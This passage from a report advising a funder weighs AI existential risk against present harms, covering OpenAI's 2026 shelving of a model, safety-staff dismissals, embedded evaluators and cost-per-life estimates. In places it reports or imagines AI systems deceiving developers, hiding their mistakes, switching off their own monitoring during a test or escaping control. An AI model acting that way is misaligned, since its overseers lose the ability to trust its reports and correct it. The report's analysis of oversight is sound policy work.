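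OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 is mixed evidence of a safety culture. In late September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is better evidence of a safety culture than any policy document. But leaders made that decision two months after a public scandal, when another accident would have been especially damaging, so we can infer little from it about whether a junior engineer could stop a test on an ordinary day. Reviewers for the Future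 of Life Institute had already criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

Within days of the shelving, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face incident, said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, but that it had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of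 the company's short-term interests. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and blame-free reporting in aviation has exceptions too. But pilots know what those exceptions are, while OpenAI's remaining staff have heard conflicting accounts of what their colleagues did wrong, so some may decide it is safer not to talk to auditors at all. The three researchers say this is already happening. If so, the dismissals have damaged reporting even if OpenAI had good reasons for them.

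Outside evaluation has made more visible progress. In 2025, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. But it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

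METR soon disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR was also free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's separate assessment of the company's research speed. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster, which is a reasonable aim. But the company could choose to end the arrangement.

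OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The researchers dismissed in the autumn had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it has not. The company's record with auditors is mixed. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office cited reports that the company might have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident.

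The White House has promised to make some of these arrangements standard. In a voluntary accord from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. A company can set up a team in three months, but it can't change its employees' attitudes that fast. Nor is having a team enough, since NASA had a safety office when it lost the shuttle Columbia. The teams will matter if they have their own budgets, can reach the board without going through product managers, and can delay a release. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the administration's task force has also begun work on a system for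 reporting incidents. The system would be more useful if employees could report to a body that has no power to punish them, as American pilots can.

The year's events mostly support Manheim's argument about incentives. Companies weakened their promises when keeping them might have let competitors get ahead, and OpenAI's executives prioritised the schedule over a warning. His worry about routines is weaker now, because AI systems fail often enough for companies to practise responding. A developer can rehearse its response to an escaped agent the way an airline rehearses its response to an engine fire.

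### Which practices suit which scenario

The funder can pay for safety culture practices separately rather than as a single package that takes five years. Some practices can work within months, as the hospital programmes did, while others depend on a generation of trained people. The times in this table are rough guesses for AI companies, since few have tried these practices for long.

| Practice | Time until useful | Scenarios | Main weakness |
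|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting of incidents and near misses | months | all three | staff must trust it |
| Named people who can stop a test or release | months | all three | leaders may overrule them |
| Outside evaluators with deep access | months | all three | companies can withdraw access |
| Drills for the escape of a current model | months | mainly early | procedures go out of date |
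| Peer review among AI companies | three to five years | middle and late | rivals may hide problems |
| Safety training in universities and professional codes | five years or more | middle and late | graduates may join companies that ignore it |
| Inspectors with legal powers to examine safety culture | five years or more | middle and late | inspections can become box-ticking |

The practices marked "all three" are worth starting now, even for someone who doubts that existential danger will ever arise. Reporting and authority to stop work also help prevent ordinary failures such as leaks and unsafe advice. They give the culture option some value in the early scenario if the companies building the most dangerous systems adopt them. A company that already has a good reporting system gains little from a second one, so the money should go first to places where the practice is missing.

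The value of funding slower practices depends more on when the funder thinks the danger is likely to come. A university course that begins in 2028 will have trained almost nobody if the danger comes in 2029. But if it comes in 2045, the course may matter more than anything a single company does now, because today's leading companies may have disappeared by then.

### How to recognise a real safety culture

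The evidence of a safety culture that is easiest to collect is also the easiest to fake, because a company can write a policy, appoint a safety officer and put everyone through an online course without changing any decisions. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, a guide on nuclearsafety.info, recommends looking for conflicts between what an organisation's leaders say they value and what its people do, then finding out what drives the behaviour. The IAEA's framework for a strong safety culture, as summarised in Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, requires managers to treat safety as a primary consideration when they allocate resources. An auditor of an AI company could therefore ask how much computing power the safety team requested, how much it got, and who decided.

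*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes stages that organisations pass through, from a "pathological" culture of blame and denial to a "generative" one in which people look for hidden weaknesses before they cause accidents. An auditor can place a company on this scale by checking what happened to people who raised concerns. False alarms are the most informative cases, since almost any manager will thank an employee who turned out to be right. If nobody has halted a test over a false alarm in the past year, employees probably need too much certainty before they dare to stop one.

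The number of incident reports can rise even as a company becomes safer. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year and staff report 20 of them. The next year it has 60 incidents, but staff trust the reporting system more and report 36. A bonus for reducing the number of reports would favor the first year, when the company was less safe.

An auditor can estimate how many incidents go unreported by planting harmless faults and counting how many staff report. If staff report 30 out of 50, the reporting rate is about 60%, so 36 reports of real incidents imply about 60 incidents in total. This assumes that real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones. If a model is hiding its mistakes, they will be harder to find, and the true number of incidents will be higher than the estimate.

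## Finding where present harms and existential risk compete for resources

A good incident-reporting system would record both a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a model that hides its mistakes, so a funder can pay for the system without deciding which problem matters more. Most other spending doesn't address present harms and existential risk together as easily. Some critics also believe that merely talking about existential risk hurts the people whom AI is harming now. If they are right, the research and culture options do harm that the funder hasn't yet counted.

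How much present harms and existential risk compete depends on which resource is scarce. A funder can spend each dollar only once, and a security engineer can't work full-time on both problems. Worry is less limited, because someone who starts to fear one danger doesn't have to stop fearing the other. Political time falls in between, because a parliament can deal with both problems in one bill but doesn't pass many bills.

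In 2018, Krakovna considered whether present harms and existential risk compete for media attention, funding and talent, and found a possible conflict only over media attention. She thought most articles about superintelligence were so alarmist that she would have been happy for the press to cover the AI of the time instead. She also thought existential-risk research had drawn very few researchers away from other work, partly because the two problems appealed to different people. The field was tiny then, so her conclusion about talent may no longer hold.

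### The distraction charge

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (named after their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models). They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they thought shifted responsibility from companies to software. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their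 products produce. They also wanted gig workers, artists, migrants and others whom AI affects to have a say.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that corporate laboratories use poor research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in summer 2023, which they call toothless. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender making a similar argument to the BBC, that companies point to a machine that might destroy humanity so that people overlook environmental damage and exploited labour.

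In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp explain why companies might prefer to focus on existential risk rather than present harms. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, and they say they take long-term risks seriously. But they argue that existential risk doesn't threaten a company's near-term profits, because either the company keeps control of its AI and goes on making money, or everyone dies and money no longer matters. Rules against discrimination or emotional manipulation would cost it money this year. A company can therefore look responsible by funding research on a future catastrophe while it resists those rules. They also describe how a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows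 that the funder had access to a powerful politician, but not that present harms received less attention as a result.

The claim that attention moves from one problem to another needs different evidence from the claim that companies gain power by choosing which problem gets discussed. A company could persuade a legislature to pass weak rules even if every voter stayed as worried about discrimination as before.

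*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version of the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For this version to hold, the talk must increase hype and investment in AI, and the extra investment must draw effort away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may also have caused the talk of existential risk. Companies also don't ignore present harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from present harms, which is the most plausible part of the charge.

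### What reading about catastrophe does to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

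Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000, US) | Study 2 (3,000, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
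| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the risk that some would appear true by chance. Only the effects of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were clearly significant after that correction. All three were increases, including one in concern about present harms.

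The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is what we would expect if the distraction charge were right, and it only just missed statistical significance. But Study 3 had more participants and found no such drop. Its result implies an effect between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as Study 2's. Study 3 had no British participants, though, so the results may differ because the headlines affected British and American readers differently.

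In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given how different a catastrophe is from a biased decision. This suggests that people used the impact scale loosely.

Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a finance minister who spends more of a budget on one has less left for the other. They saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news coverage, and they were members of the public, not legislators or grantmakers. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, which is closer to politics, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

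*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, also takes the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

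### Attention outside the laboratory

Public interest in existential risk jumped in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, and a statement on extinction signed by leading researchers and executives. Interest in some present harms also rose, which suggests that public attention isn't fixed. Compared with the months just after ChatGPT's launch, Google searches for "AI ethics" rose by about one standard deviation and searches for "algorithmic bias" by about half a standard deviation, though searches for autonomous weapons fell.

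Interest in AI was growing overall, so searches about present harms might have risen even more without the talk of extinction. In a regression that controls for general interest in AI, most of the effects are close to zero. Copyright is the main exception. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about as much. These are correlations, and a lawsuit or a television interview could also produce them.

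Governments' agendas in late 2023 give mixed evidence on whether present harms and existential risk compete for attention. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and an order can be lengthened to fit more subjects. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later had only two days to divide among subjects. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were a better place for the other harms. That is a sensible reason if those processes are working, but setting those harms aside is also what critics mean by distraction.

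Specialists, too, still worry about present harms. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. These answers don't clearly favour either present harms or existential risk, since a cyberattack might empty a pensioner's bank account or bring down a power grid.

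Campaigners against existential risk may even need to talk about present harms to win support. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on mobilising the public, concludes that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting activism, and that concern rises more when people hear about dangers close to them, such as losing their jobs.

### Money and people

The figures on funding are poor. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million as Open Philanthropy's total giving to AI safety as of 2023. The grantmaker, which has since changed its name, committed more than that in 2025 alone. Grants to well-known groups working on present harms are far smaller. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two. Both grants were larger per year than Ford's 2021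 grants to the same groups, so the talk of extinction in spring 2023 had not led Ford to cut its support for them. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but didn't say over how many years.

Lists of grants leave out most of the work on present harms, such as banks checking credit models, consumer-protection agencies pursuing fraudsters, and unions negotiating over automation. They also omit what AI companies themselves spend on safety. There seems to be no count of staff working on present harms to compare with the estimated 1,100 in AI safety, and it would be hard to decide whom to include. These figures therefore can't show which problem gets more resources.

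Even perfect spending totals wouldn't show whether one problem had taken money from the other, because they don't show what donors would have done instead. Krakovna argued that people who gave to research on advanced AI would not otherwise have paid for work on immediate problems. That is plausible for a donor who cares only about existential risk, but it doesn't apply to the funder with $1 billion, who is seriously considering all three options.

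Work on present harms and work on existential risk probably compete most for people where both need the same skills. Suppose a country has 40 people who can examine an advanced AI model properly, and a new institute for catastrophic risk hires 25 of them. The consumer regulator then has 15 left to recruit from, however large its budget. Training more people would solve this, but only after several years. Until then, a grant that pays for new posts may just move staff from one problem to the other.

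### Attempts at reconciliation

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". He suggested that the more important division was between people who build AI for intellectual reasons and people who build it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists could then be allies, since both want AI to benefit society, but they could still disagree about how to divide a budget.

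Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a more practical case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency plans of those worried about the long term. They also argued that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could strongly affect later outcomes. For example, a regulator that wins the right to inspect credit models in 2027 will already have inspectors and legal precedents when it needs to examine something more dangerous. Its staff would still have to learn new skills, because checking a credit model for discrimination doesn't teach them how to catch a deceptive one. Bad precedents, such as letting companies choose their own auditors, also last.

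Prunkl and Whittlestone looked for the motives behind the division. Some researchers prefer problems that are certain and well understood, while others prefer problems whose effects could be extreme, and it is hard to find a problem that satisfies both. Moral views also matter, since someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on fairness whatever they think about superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to state such assumptions openly. This would prevent some pointless quarrels, but researchers who understand each other's assumptions may still compete for the same funding.

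*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) suggests managing AI risks as companies manage theirs. A chemical company prepares for a spill next week and for the day when its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable, and its executives don't dismiss either concern as a distraction from the other. They rate each risk by its likelihood and impact, and respond in proportion. They may reduce a risk, insure against it, stop the activity that causes it, or knowingly accept it. As an illustration, the paper rates runaway AI as unlikely but extremely damaging, and bias as very likely but less damaging.

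This method makes it harder to ignore either risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on each. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to use it because they see the choice of which risks to measure as political. Müller and Spielkamp object that if anyone multiplies even a small chance of extinction by countless future lives, no present harm can compete. They say the two agendas are compatible in principle, but that this calculation is "designed to override the other". Their objection is serious for a funder who gives future generations that much weight, but much weaker for one who mainly wants to stop AI from killing people who are alive today.

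In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas make the proposal that requires the least of each side. They suggest an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military AI as possible examples. They think even this limited agreement may be unlikely, since Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. A funder can still check whether a particular measure would help with both problems, even if the two sides don't trust each other.

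### When present harms build towards a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms and existential risk are connected, because smaller harms could build up and leave society too weak to recover from a shock. She calls this build-up accumulative risk.

She imagines the world in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into homes through smart appliances, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

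In an earlier, related paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that existing AI could make other existential dangers worse, even without superintelligence. They described ways this could happen but did not estimate how likely each one is, leaving that to later work.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's view is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the world recovered from COVID-19, partly because scientists and manufacturers in different countries could work together. Her scenario also depends on an enormous cyberattack and includes AI-assisted bioterrorism, so it is hard to tell how much of the catastrophe comes from the accumulated harms. Still, a society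 whose members trust nothing they read would plausibly cope worse with a shock.

Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. An unfair loan decision is wrong even if it does nothing to make a collapse more likely. To estimate how much work on a particular harm would reduce existential risk, the funder could multiply

chance of an accumulative catastrophe × share of that chance due to the harm × fraction of the harm removed.

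With invented values of 1%, 10% and 5%, $1 billion would remove 0.5 basis points, about a third of what the research or culture option achieves at 30/35/35. Nobody has measured these inputs. The formula also assumes that each unit of harm adds the same amount of risk. If society were close to a tipping point, as Kasirzadeh fears it could be, a small reduction in harm might lower risk much more.

Even if present harms can cause an existential catastrophe, Kasirzadeh doesn't think the same measures will deal with both. Against a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, she recommends central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. Against an accumulative one, she recommends many separate bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look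 for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches, but they can conflict. Central control gives a few governments and companies more power over AI, and concentrated power is one of the harms Gebru and colleagues want to reduce.

The same remedy can also work for problems with very different causes. For example, an outsider with the right to inspect an AI system might discover both that its training data is biased and that the model has learned to cheat.

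### Six measures

There is little direct evidence on how these measures affect both problems, so this table relies on how each one works.

| Measure | Present harms | Existential risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | reveals repeated failures | reveals warning signs, such as concealment | helps both |
| Liability for damage | makes companies pay for it | weak, since no company could pay for a catastrophe | helps both, unequally |
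| Bias audits | find discrimination | little direct effect | mainly helps one |
| Model security | keeps stolen models from criminals | keeps dangerous models from spreading | mainly helps one |
| Limits on training | little effect on systems already in use | may gain time for safety work | mainly helps one |
| Openly released weights | allow outside scrutiny, but also abuse | allow outside research, but nobody can recall them | sets the aims against each other |

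Incident reporting helps with present harms and existential risk only if the rules cover both. If companies have to report only incidents that kill people or cost millions, the regulator won't hear about a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. If they have to report only customer complaints, it won't hear about a model that switched off its own monitoring during a test and hurt nobody. The regulator also needs enough staff to sort the reports, because five cases of concealment could easily be missed among 10,000 complaints about chatbots.

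Liability is much better at preventing ordinary damage than catastrophes. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion. It can pay in full for $50 million of unlawful discrimination, but if it caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay at most 2%. It therefore has far too little financial reason to prevent the larger harm, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to bring a claim. Liability still reduces existential risk to some extent if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones.

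Bias audits and model security compete more directly for the funder's money. An audit might compare how often a bank's model turns down equally reliable borrowers from different neighbourhoods, but it wouldn't show whether a more advanced model would deceive its developers. Better security makes a powerful model harder to steal, but does nothing for someone who gets bad advice from the official version. To choose between them, the funder has to decide how much reduction in existential risk would justify giving up an improvement in fairness. The two can also conflict, because auditors need information that security teams want to keep secret. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and some of those details could help a rival or a thief.

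A limit on the computing power used for training would leave today's hiring software and chatbots as they are. If it applied only to newcomers, it would also protect the companies that are already ahead. A legislature might also argue about the limit for a year and never reach the rules on discrimination. Putting both in one bill might avoid this. Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two camps could cooperate in this way while politicians are paying attention to AI, but an unpopular limit could cause the whole bill to fail.

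People who work on present harms disagree even among themselves about whether developers should release their models' weights. University researchers can study an open model without asking its developer for permission, and small companies can adapt it instead of depending on a few large companies. But fraudsters and makers of deepfake pornography can also remove its safeguards, and so could someone planning a much larger attack. A developer could preserve much of the benefit for research by keeping the weights private and letting approved outsiders examine the model closely. However, small companies would still depend on the developer, and the developer could refuse access to its critics unless the law specified who was entitled to it.

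## Comparing the value of reducing present harms and existential risk

Lives saved are the easiest measure for comparing work on present harms with work on existential risk, because charities already estimate the cost of saving a life. A funder can start by counting only people who are alive when the danger arises. This makes work on existential risk harder to justify, because the benefit to later generations is left out.

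### The break-even point

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that, among the charities GiveWell recommends, the average cost per life saved from 2022 to 2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. In 2025, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life.

Suppose the present-harms option does equally well. Then $1 billion saves 200,000 lives, and

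200,000 ÷ 8.3 billion people = 0.0024%, or 0.24 basis points.

Reducing extinction risk by 0.24 basis points therefore saves as many people, on average, as the present-harms option. On the funder's earlier figures, the research option reduces the risk by 1.36 basis points, equivalent to saving about 1.1 million lives at a cost of roughly $890 per life. The culture option reduces it by 1.55 basis points, equivalent to about 1.3 million lives at roughly $780 per life. Both options beat the present-harms option unless the funder has overstated their leverage about sixfold.

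Work on fraud or unfair lending is unlikely to save lives for $5,000 each. Malaria nets can save lives at that price because they cost about $6 each and go to places where many young children die of malaria. The $5,000 figure is more useful as the price of the best alternative for a funder who could give to any cause. That price may rise as GiveWell grants more money, because the best opportunities get money first (GiveWell, 2021). GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice its 2025 total. In GiveWell's 2021 example, the first $1 million of nets saves lives at $5,000 each and the next $2 million at $8,000 each. At $8,000, the break-even point falls to 0.15 basis points.

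### How easily the margin could disappear

Some of the sixfold margin disappears even if the leverage figures are right. Some existential catastrophes, such as a takeover that leaves everyone alive, kill nobody. If half the risk that research removes is of this kind, research saves half as many lives. Malaria nets also mostly save young children, who might gain 60 more years each, while an average victim of extinction might lose 40. Counting years of life instead of lives cuts the value of research by another third. If 30% of the research money also replaces what companies would have spent anyway, the 1.36 basis points shrink to the equivalent of 0.32, only 1.3 times the break-even point. (These inputs are invented too, and few people would count permanent rule by machines as no loss at all.)

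The leverage figures could easily be wrong as well. The funder might estimate one by multiplying the chance that a project produces a useful result, the chance that AI companies adopt it, and the share of the danger it then removes. Overstating each factor by 80% would overstate the product almost sixfold. The timeline matters less, since research still removes 0.54 basis points on the slow forecaster's probabilities, and culture removes 0.80 on the fast forecaster's.

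The funder's figures can be checked against the total size of the risk. If AI poses a 5% existential risk, $1 billion has to remove only about one part in 2,000 of it to break even. If the risk is 0.1%, the money has to remove one part in 40. The 1.36 basis points claimed for research would then be about a seventh of the total risk, so someone who thinks the risk is that small should not believe the funder's figures.

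But research can be worthwhile even if it will probably achieve very little. With a 70% chance of removing 0.1 basis points of risk and a 30% chance of removing 3, it removes 0.97 on average, four times the break-even point. The funder should therefore check whether this average is an overestimate once it includes any cases where the research speeds up a race and increases the risk.

### What a government should pay

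Governments often put a money value on preventing deaths. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

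In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by its rules on fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency said its old method conveyed too much certainty. Any single figure can do that, but a regulator who states costs in dollars and puts no dollar value on the lives saved may give those lives too little weight. A range of values would show both the uncertainty and the benefit.

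In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. These combine to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

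Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme of vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Their best guess is that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

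The weakest input is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a large set of worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but on their own estimate of the risk, a reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's total risk, and a reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter.

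Their argument is addressed to governments, which ask whether the benefit to their citizens exceeds the cost. A donor asks whether the same money would save more people elsewhere, and so can accept the argument and still prefer malaria nets. Worldwide, a 0.1-point reduction in risk saves at least 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each, and a 0.5-point reduction saves them at $16,000 each. That is excellent value for a government that spends millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens, but it is between 3 and 16 times what GiveWell estimates it costs to save a life.

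The AI part of the programme may be much better value than the rest. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the remaining cost is for protection against pandemics. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, $10 billion would save 2 million lives. The AI work would match that if it produced about 8% of the programme's best-guess reduction in risk.

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving out later generations. They think voters would reject heavy sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending than governments do now. They expect a policy based on this analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the far future.

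### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

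In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. The main version assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to later generations. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

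He also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. That is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, as Gilson (2026) reports.

Spending 15.8% of output each year fails a simple cost-benefit check. If output is $85,000 per person, the spending costs about $134,000 per person over ten years. In the model, it reduces the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, or about a quarter of the cost.

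The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The March 2025 draft measures safety spending as a share of ten years' GDP, but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. This makes safety look ten times as valuable, relative to its cost, as it should. When both are measured in annual units, the same inputs imply spending nothing. The mismatch would also inflate the simulation results.

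Jones's broader point still holds if the risk is higher. With the units corrected and his other inputs unchanged, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so a government that accepted those estimates would still have reason to spend heavily.

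If spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes 25 basis points of risk, as in Jones's model, each $1 billion removes an average of 0.0008 basis points, about 1/300 of the break-even amount. But Jones assumed this effectiveness rather than measuring it, and on his curve the first billion does only slightly more good than the average billion. If the 25 basis points were instead divided equally among the doublings of total spending from $1 billion to a year's GDP, as in Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, going from $1 billion to $2 billion would remove about 1.7 basis points, seven times the break-even amount.

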